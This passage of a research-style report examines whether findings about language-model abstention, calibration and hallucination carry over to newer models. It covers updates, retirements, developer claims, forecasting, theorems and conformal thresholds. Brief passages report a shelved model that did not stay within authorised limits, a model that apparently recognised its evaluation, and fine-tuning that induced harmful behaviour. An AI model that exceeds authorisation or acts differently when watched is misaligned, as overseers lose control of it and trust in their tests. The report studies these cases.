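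An update can also change a score without changing the ability the test is meant to measure. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% of the problems and the March version still passed 52%. An automatic judge of abstention could similarly give wrong scores if an update changed how a model expresses uncertainty.

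The comparison was possible because OpenAI had kept both versions available. A model's name often doesn't identify a single version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in OpenAI's programming interface (API). The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests. Only seven of Iacono's 40 papers gave a dated version or an equally precise identifier.

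Kaplan's own experiment shows how a routine check can miss a change. He trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a copy trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful behaved no differently from one trained only on correct advice, and a change appeared only when the share reached 90%. With reasoning off, behaviour worsened steadily as the share rose. Kaplan measured self-interested and harmful behaviour, not abstention, but the result is a good reason to check an updated model both with and without reasoning.

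Once a developer retires a closed model, outsiders can no longer repeat tests on it. OpenAI classes a model as active, deprecated or shut down. A deprecated model accepts requests through the standard API until its shutdown date. Names that suggest continuity can also expire, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* includes a May 2026 notice for gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest.

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, checked 8,931 mentions of the 50 most-used models in biomedical papers against the models' retirement dates. In 41.6% of these mentions, the model's retirement date fell before the paper's publication or within two years after it. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after its retirement.

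The dates that Wolfrath and colleagues collected also cover several models from studies of abstention and calibration.

| Model | Study that tested it | Retirement date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | Tian and colleagues | 21 July 2025 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Kirichenko and colleagues | 24 September 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hsiao | 20 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 | Tian and colleagues | 23 October 2026 |
| o1 | Kirichenko and colleagues | 23 October 2026 |
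| GPT-5 | ffrench-Constant and colleagues | 11 December 2026 |

The dates in late 2026 were still plans when Wolfrath and colleagues recorded them in July, and developers can change them. Google retired Gemini 1.5 Pro more than two months before Kirichenko and colleagues presented their results for it at NeurIPS. As of July, GPT-4o, the remaining closed model in AbstentionBench, had no retirement date. A user's thread title on OpenAI's developer forum gives 14 January 2027, but this is not an official notice. If that date is right, outsiders will soon be unable to test any of AbstentionBench's three closed models, while the 17 open-weight ones will remain available.

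Researchers can still study a retired model's saved responses, but they cannot ask it new questions or try different prompts. Chen and colleagues published their prompts and the models' responses, so others can score the responses again with a better method. In AbstentionBench, o1's recall on science questions peaked at medium reasoning effort. After o1 shuts down, nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the test to find out whether that peak was noise.

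Retirement also affects models that researchers use as tools, such as the grader that AA-Omniscience was using when Google withdrew it. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (Gomes, Palomba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 software engineering studies that used language models as tools and found that researchers substantially underreported the resulting threats to validity, including dependence on a particular model.

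### What developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its flagship model of September 2026, gives one hallucination score. On an internal benchmark where lower is better, Astra scored 4.2% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 12.2%. OpenAI also describes Astra as three times less likely than Sol to misstate what it can do, which is close to the ratio of the two scores (2.9), so the benchmark probably measures false claims about the model's own abilities. If so, it does not measure how often Astra gives a false birthday, or whether Astra would detect that a question about a ladder omits its length.

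The page has no figures for abstention or calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine other recent model families, and those reports left out calibration too.

Outsiders can't check the 4.2% figure without the benchmark's questions and scoring rules, and OpenAI gives no scores on that benchmark for other developers' models. Its earlier figures for gpt-5-thinking-mini were more useful because they came from SimpleQA, a public test, and separated right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Anyone with access to the model could try to reproduce them. Outsiders have tested Astra's factual knowledge since its release, and the model led AA-Omniscience in September, but that result doesn't verify OpenAI's hallucination score.

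The settings behind a developer's figures may also differ from those users get. OpenAI ran its tests in a research environment or through the API, and notes that ChatGPT's responses may differ slightly. For each test, it reported the score from the best-scoring reasoning effort, so a user who picks one setting may not get the best result on every task. The setting could matter a great deal for abstention, since changing it shifted some models' hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience by almost 20 points.

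Independent testers can get a very different score from the one a developer reports for the same model. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, using OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in September 2026 that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup. The puzzles don't measure abstention, but the gap shows how much a headline score can depend on setup choices disclosed only in a footnote.

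### Models that stay in the laboratory

Some models never reach the public. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Outsiders may never be able to test the model and check whatever OpenAI learned about its abstention or calibration.

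If developers decide what to release partly by looking at test results, the released models are not a random sample of those they train. Suppose a developer trains four versions of a model, with hallucination rates of 30%, 45%, 60% and 75%, and releases the one with the lowest rate. Outsiders will measure a rate of 30%, although the average of the four is 52.5%. If the developer chooses on some other quality, such as staying within authorised limits, the released version's hallucination rate will be unrepresentative only to the extent that this quality is related to hallucination.

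Staff may also use a released model without the public version's safeguards. On one of OpenAI's internal safety tests for models that operate a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% by itself and 4.3% with an automatic reviewer (lower is safer).

Safeguards can also produce refusals that look like abstentions. OpenAI left Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three science benchmarks because they refuse most of the questions. OpenAI describes another Anthropic model, Mythos, as Fable with fewer safeguards. Fable could score as very cautious and Mythos as reckless on a test that counted every refusal as an abstention, even if both knew the same facts.

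Giving outsiders access before release helps, but they may still not be able to reach a conclusion. Kaplan cites a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A model that recognised a test of abstention might be more careful during the test than with ordinary users. Kaplan looked for a similar effect in his own experiments and found no sign of it, but could not rule it out.

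Outsiders have sometimes confirmed what developers found on private models. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated, using Anthropic models that were not available to the public. Tao and colleagues, and later Kissling and colleagues, found the same pattern in open models. Their results are better evidence that the pattern is general than further tests on Anthropic's models would have been.

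### Forecasting from other models' scores

Researchers without access to a model could try to predict how it would score. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) describe one method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They derived scaling laws from the benchmark scores of about 100 existing models, whereas the conventional method is to train a series of models of increasing size and fit a curve to the results.

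Ruan and colleagues started with a table of models' scores on standard benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few combined scores can summarise most of the differences between them. The researchers calculated these combined scores using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, and treated them as measures of underlying capability. Within a model family, each measure rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Families differ in how much capability they get from the same amount of computing power.

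The next step is to relate these measures to the test of interest. If a model has capability scores S₁, S₂ and S₃, its predicted score on a test that runs from 0 to 1 is

1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃)).

The values of a and b come from models that have already taken the test. For example, suppose only one capability matters, with a = −1 and b = 0.5. A model with a capability of 0 would score 27%, and one with a capability of 2 would score 50%. For a new model with a capability of 4, the forecast is 73%. Ruan and colleagues report that such curves, given GPT-4's results on simpler tests, predicted its performance on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions.

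The method works if models with the same capabilities get similar scores on the test, but such models often abstain at different rates. Song and colleagues' two versions of Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 1% and 81% of the same unanswerable mathematics problems, depending on whether their training had included such problems. Their accuracy on answerable problems differed much less. If the two versions have the same capability scores, the curve gives them the same forecast. The forecast with the smallest squared error is 41%, which is 40 points off for both. This can also happen between commercial releases. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy on AA-Omniscience as Gemini 3 Pro but a far lower hallucination rate.

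Calibration tends to improve with accuracy, but accuracy alone can be a poor basis for forecasting it. Two of the copies that Finlay and colleagues trained with different rewards had almost the same accuracy on science questions but very different calibration errors. A forecast based on accuracy would have missed nearly all of that difference.

One remedy is to fit a separate curve for each kind of training, such as one for models rewarded for abstaining and another for models that are not. Ruan and colleagues did something similar for techniques such as asking a model to reason step by step, and predicted how much these would help as models improved. To choose the right curve for a closed model, forecasters would have to know how the developer had trained it.

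The method also needs information about the new model, either scores on other benchmarks or the amount of computing used to train it. A developer may disclose neither for a model it has not released. For the strongest released models, many scores are close to the maximum. Astra scored 96.0% on the science test GPQA Diamond and 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, so these benchmarks would barely distinguish it from a stronger successor.

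It is unclear whether anyone has tested how well capability scores predict abstention or calibration in later models. A fair test would fit curves relating the scores to these behaviors in models released before a certain date, publish predictions for later models, and then test those models. It should also compare the predictions with a simpler forecast that each new model will abstain as often as its predecessor. If the curves were no more accurate than that forecast, the capability scores would add nothing useful to what users already knew from the previous model.

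## Which kinds of finding can be expected to last?

Some findings about abstention are more likely than others to hold for models that outsiders have not tested. This depends largely on whether the finding is supported by a mathematical proof, a statistical procedure with a guarantee, an experiment that changed one step of training, or only a score.

| Support | Example | Does it hold for a new model? |
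|---|---|---|
| Theorem | A calibrated pretrained model gets some one-off facts wrong | Yes, if the model meets the assumptions |
| Statistical guarantee | At most 10% of questions get a wrong answer | Yes, if someone sets the threshold again for that model and those questions |
| Controlled comparison | Preference training raised overconfidence in four recipes | Perhaps, if the developer uses a similar step in a similar recipe |
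| Score or ranking | Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in the first AA-Omniscience results | There is no particular reason to expect it |

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated pretrained model must hallucinate at a certain rate, whatever its architecture. Their theorem covers facts that follow no rule, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. A model that hasn't read such a fact can only guess. Kalai and colleagues extended the result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to models that respond to prompts and to training text that contains "I don't know".

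The rate depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's six times, Marie Curie's twice, and those of two unknown people once each. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so the "singleton rate" is 20%. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next mention will be of someone new.

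With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate on such facts is at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the singleton rate, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the minimum is

0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ = 0.18 − δ.

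With a million examples, the lower bound drops to about 0.08 − δ, and with 100,000 it is below zero and therefore uninformative. The theorem needs a lot of text to give an informative bound, but developers of large models have that much. Collecting even more may not remove the problem, because in many kinds of data the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows.

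The formula gives the error rate for questions asked as often as they appear in the training text, and most of those are about well-known people. So it can't predict a model's score on a benchmark that asks mainly about obscure people.

### Why a model that abstains escapes

The term δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to a set of responses and their total probability in the training text. The set contains every response to which the model gives a probability above 1/E.

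Suppose the training text always gives a birthday. A model has learned enough to answer 80% of the questions correctly, and developers have trained it to say "I don't know" to the other 20%. The model's responses have a total probability of 1 under the model but only 0.8 in the training text, because the abstentions never occur there. So δ is 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate of 20%, and the formula permits an error rate of zero.

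This model is miscalibrated only in the sense that it no longer imitates its training text. Its stated confidence could still be perfectly accurate, so the theorem doesn't imply that users must choose between accurate confidence and few errors. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", meaning models without post-training. Their example is a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which outputs "I don't know" for everything else and never hallucinates.

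The theorem therefore supports the prediction that an unreleased model, if pretrained in the usual way, made errors on one-off facts at the end of pretraining. How often the finished model makes these errors depends on post-training, which the theorem does not cover.

### Objections to the theorem

The theorem does not seem to explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Models often invent references to books and articles, but most real publications appear many times in training text, for example on authors' web pages and in library indexes. Few appear only once, so the minimum error rate should be low. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, replies that other causes can push the error rate above the minimum. It suggests that a neural network stores titles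 less reliably than a database does. This reply removes the contradiction, but it also means the theorem may explain only some of the hallucinations users encounter.

The minimum error rate in the proofs still applies to real models, even though some of the assumptions are unrealistic. The proofs assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, and Kalai and Vempala also assume that the world doesn't change. Both assumptions make the model's task easier, so real models should make more errors. The proofs also assume that unseen facts follow no pattern, which limits the questions they cover. A model can work out a sum it has never seen, and Kalai and Vempala accept that there is no statistical reason for it to hallucinate on such questions.

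Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid the errors it may lead to. They use "innovation" to mean the total probability a model gives to statements that do not occur in its training data. Suppose that only one in a thousand unseen statements is true and the model cannot tell which. If it gives 30% of its probability to unseen statements, it will hallucinate about 29.97% of the time on average, whether or not it is calibrated. A model can avoid this by saying "I don't know", provided the phrase occurs in its training data.

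Das and Srivastava expect abstract results of this kind to hold largely regardless of architecture, perhaps even for architectures not yet invented, if the framework is realistic enough. Their own framework counts a statement as true only if the source of the training data could contain it. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating if it made a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. Since real models write new and true sentences all the time, the result applies best to arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

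A theorem can also remain true but stop being relevant to current models. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which predicts each word from only the previous two must fail at least half the time on a simple test. The test is to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" with "her mind" and the same sentence about a man with "his mind", and the model fails because the pronoun is more than two words back. Such models were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, but current ones use far more than two words of context. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out and counts correctly. A better model can fix errors like these, but not errors about facts it has no way to work out, such as a stranger's birthday.

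The finding that right-or-wrong grading favours guessing holds even for models with web search, but it will matter only while developers care about tests graded this way. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025 gave no credit for "I don't know", and the people who run those benchmarks can change that.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal abstention offers a limit on errors without any theory of why models make them. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) applies it to question answering. The rule itself is simple, as *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) sets out: give each response a confidence score and abstain if the score is below a threshold λ. The work lies in choosing λ:

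1. Collect questions with known answers, of the kind that users will ask. Suppose there are 99.
2. Have the model answer each question several times and judge how similar its own responses are. Use their agreement as the confidence score.
3. Mark each answer right or wrong.
4. Choose the highest acceptable error rate, such as 10%. Find the lowest threshold at which the number of wrong answers given, plus one, is at most 10% of 100. This allows nine wrong answers.
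5. Answer a new question only if the confidence score reaches that threshold.

The extra one in step 4 allows for the system getting the new question wrong. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the chance of a wrong answer is at most 10%, averaged over the sets of questions that someone might have collected. This holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the system then abstains more.

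In the experiments, the method kept errors within the limit on several sets of questions. It abstained much less than methods based on log-probabilities on a set with long responses, and did about as well as those methods on short trivia answers.

The limit of 10% in this example applies to all questions, including those on which the system abstains. If it answered only 20 of the 99 and got nine wrong, it would meet the limit although 45% of its answers were false. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit the error rate among the answers given instead. They fix a list of K possible thresholds in advance and add a safety margin to the error rate observed at each one. If n is the number of answers given and d is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, the margin is

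√(ln(K/d) / 2n).

This invented example has 1,500 questions, five thresholds and a 5% risk of failure. The system answers when its uncertainty score is at or below the threshold.

| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong | Error rate | Error rate plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 11.7% |
| 0.4 | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.6 | 800 | 32 | 4.0% | 9.4% |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | 10.8% |
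| 1.0 | 1,500 | 225 | 15.0% | 18.9% |

For a 10% limit, the method picks 0.6, the highest threshold that meets it. The 0.2 threshold fails despite its low error rate because 200 answers are too few to be sure it meets the limit. If every threshold fails, the method reports that the model can't meet the limit.

Dong and Shinnou's theorem doesn't cover their step-by-step algorithm as written, because the algorithm takes its thresholds from the test scores and leaves K out of the margin. The guarantee holds only for the procedure in the proof.

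Their proof also assumes that the model stays fixed and that future questions come from the same distribution as the ones used to set the threshold. Suppose an update halved every uncertainty score in the example and left the answers unchanged. All 1,500 answers would then pass the old threshold of 0.6, and 15% would be wrong. New kinds of question can cause similar problems. Moon found that confidence estimates adjusted on one trivia collection failed on another.

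The method can last for many generations of models, but each threshold works for only one model and one kind of question. Users need a new set of labelled questions for every release, and for a closed model they also need to know when the provider has changed it.

### One change to training

Researchers can train two copies of a model that differ in a single step and measure that step's effect. This rules out differences in pretraining or architecture as explanations. But the step may have a different effect in another developer's training recipe, as the conflicting results on size in Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 show.

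Repeating the comparison in other training recipes helps, but a few repeats are weak evidence. Moon found that preference training raised overconfidence in all four recipes tested. If preference training were equally likely to raise or lower overconfidence in each recipe, all four results would still agree one time in eight. The four recipes were also related, which makes chance agreement more likely.

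A comparison is more likely to apply to later models when researchers can check the explanation for it in a new training recipe. If reasoning training weakens abstention because its rewards favour guessing, the effect should appear where abstaining earns no reward and shrink where the developer rewards abstaining. The commit-abstain circuit that Nguyen and colleagues found in five model families may be another explanation of this kind. The size of an effect is less likely to carry over than its direction, because the size depends on how much of the training the developer devotes to the step that causes the effect.

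Successes are also better evidence than failures, a point that *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (Ong, 2024) makes about research in cognitive science. If one model can do a task, its training was sufficient for that task, whatever later models do. A model's failure doesn't show that all models trained that way must fail, because a newer one may succeed.

OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained often enough on SimpleQA to permanently refute the claim that reasoning models cannot abstain. The low recall of the two reasoning models in AbstentionBench shows only how those two behaved. Successes also need checking because a model may have memorised the test, which Ong gives as a reason to distrust some of them.

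### What a ranking leaves out

A small experiment in the *Nature* paper shows the difference between comparing each model with itself and ranking models against each other. Kalai and colleagues asked four models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, with and without a consistency check. In the check, the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table gives each model's score without the check, then with it.

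| Model | Accuracy | One-point penalty, not mentioned in the prompt | One-point penalty, explained in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check lowered accuracy and raised both penalised scores in all four models. The models' ranking was less stable. Without the check, Claude came last on accuracy, second on the penalised score when the prompt did not mention the penalty, and last when the prompt explained it. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied on accuracy, but their order reversed between the two penalised scores.

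Kalai and colleagues warn that their comparison is "not a controlled evaluation across models", because they used default settings and did not adjust for cost. This warning applies mainly to the ranking. The effect of the check appeared in models from four developers, so it is more likely than the ranking to hold for other models. But it could shrink in a later model that already abstains when unsure, or in one that repeats the same wrong answer both times.

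With penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by always abstaining. Their successors may behave differently.

### Testing whether a finding lasts

Researchers can rerun the same test on every major release, as Artificial Analysis does with AA-Omniscience. The questions, prompts, settings and grader have to stay the same. When a provider withdraws the grader, researchers should also use the new one to score the old models' saved responses. Any change in those scores then comes from the grader, and researchers can allow for it when scoring new models.

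Researchers can estimate how well a result carries over before any new model appears by leaving out one model family at a time and predicting its result from the others. Suppose reasoning training changed abstention recall by −20, −18, −22, −15 and +5 points in five families. Using the average of the first four to predict the fifth gives about −19, which is off by 24 points. Repeating this for each family gives an average error of 9.5 points. That average is a better guide to how far off a prediction for a sixth family might be than a margin of error calculated from thousands of questions.

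Researchers should test a prediction by leaving out whole model families. Related models tend to behave alike, so if researchers left out only one of AbstentionBench's 13 Llama descendants, the 12 that remained would make the prediction look more accurate than it is. This similarity also reduces the effective sample size.

A stricter test is to publish a forecast for the next generation and score it afterwards. As an illustration, the AA-Omniscience figures from March 2026 include six comparisons between successive releases: two for Gemini, two for GPT, and one each for Claude Opus and GLM. Suppose a forecaster had given an 80% chance of improvement each time.

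| Measure | Releases that improved | Brier score of the 80% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 3 of 6 | 0.34 |
| Net score | 5 of 6 | 0.14 |

A forecaster who always said 50% would have scored 0.25, and lower is better. Predicting that newer models improve would therefore have worked well for the net score but worse than always saying 50% for the hallucination rate. Six steps is a very small sample, the effort settings differed in some of them, and examples are easy to pick with hindsight. A forecast should name the measure, the test version, the reasoning effort and the deadline before the model is released.

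### Keeping a record

All of these tests depend on knowing exactly what earlier researchers did. The eight guidelines in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) recommend that researchers report model versions and settings, describe the whole system as well as the model, save session logs, include an open model for comparison, and explain the study's limitations. The guidelines are for software engineering, but these points apply equally well to studies of abstention.

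Baltes and colleagues describe a study of 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI models and supplied their code or data. Only five of these were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Baltes and colleagues also cite evidence that changing only the format of a prompt can change accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, so papers need to report much more than a model's name and a score.

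Researchers can still use open models and saved responses after closed models are no longer available. They should save several responses to each question. Ong recommends measuring how much the responses vary instead of setting the temperature to zero to suppress the variation.

For closed models, Ong also asks researchers to give the date of access. Kalai and colleagues do this in both versions of their paper. In the later version, they report asking three models on 11 November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, and each invented a different expansion. They list one model as "GPT-5 (auto)", which does not identify a fixed version, so the date is especially useful.

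### The case for snapshots

Ong worries that results about current models may become obsolete within months, and suggests that cognitive scientists prioritize research that produces more lasting knowledge. A reasonable reply is that many people only need an answer that holds for a few months. A company choosing between two models this week needs to know which makes fewer serious errors on its own kind of question, not a law about all language models. It can repeat the comparison the next time it has to choose.

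Ong agrees that cataloguing the failures of current models is important, and objects only to drawing lasting conclusions from them. Old results are also needed to measure change. For example, the AA-Omniscience scores from November 2025 are the baseline for measuring how much the best models had improved by September 2026.

A test meant to tell users how a model behaves at one point in time should resemble the way they use it. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty for errors in the prompt, but they acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A test with an ordinary prompt may therefore better predict how the model behaves in everyday use, even if a test with stated penalties shows more about what the model can do.

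### Rewriting one sentence

Careful wording can make clear how far a finding about models tested at one time applies. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) covers ten models that take several kinds of input, and concludes that "no model achieves calibrated abstention". In the test, up to three inputs conflict with the facts. Models should answer if at least one input is still reliable and abstain if none is.

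The sentence could easily be read as a claim about every model. It also depends on a standard that the paper applies inconsistently. Two of the models abstained on only 5% to 12% of the items with two unreliable inputs, which the paper treats as a failure. But the paper reports that people almost never abstained on those items, so these rates may have been close to right.

The evidence is clearer for items with three unreliable inputs, and it supports a narrower claim:

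On items with three unreliable inputs, human annotators abstained about 98% of the time, while none of the ten models tested abstained more than 82% of the time.

A finding should appear with the model versions, test dates and prompt used. The prompt matters because asking for step-by-step reasoning brought abstention closer to human judgment in eight of the ten models tested.
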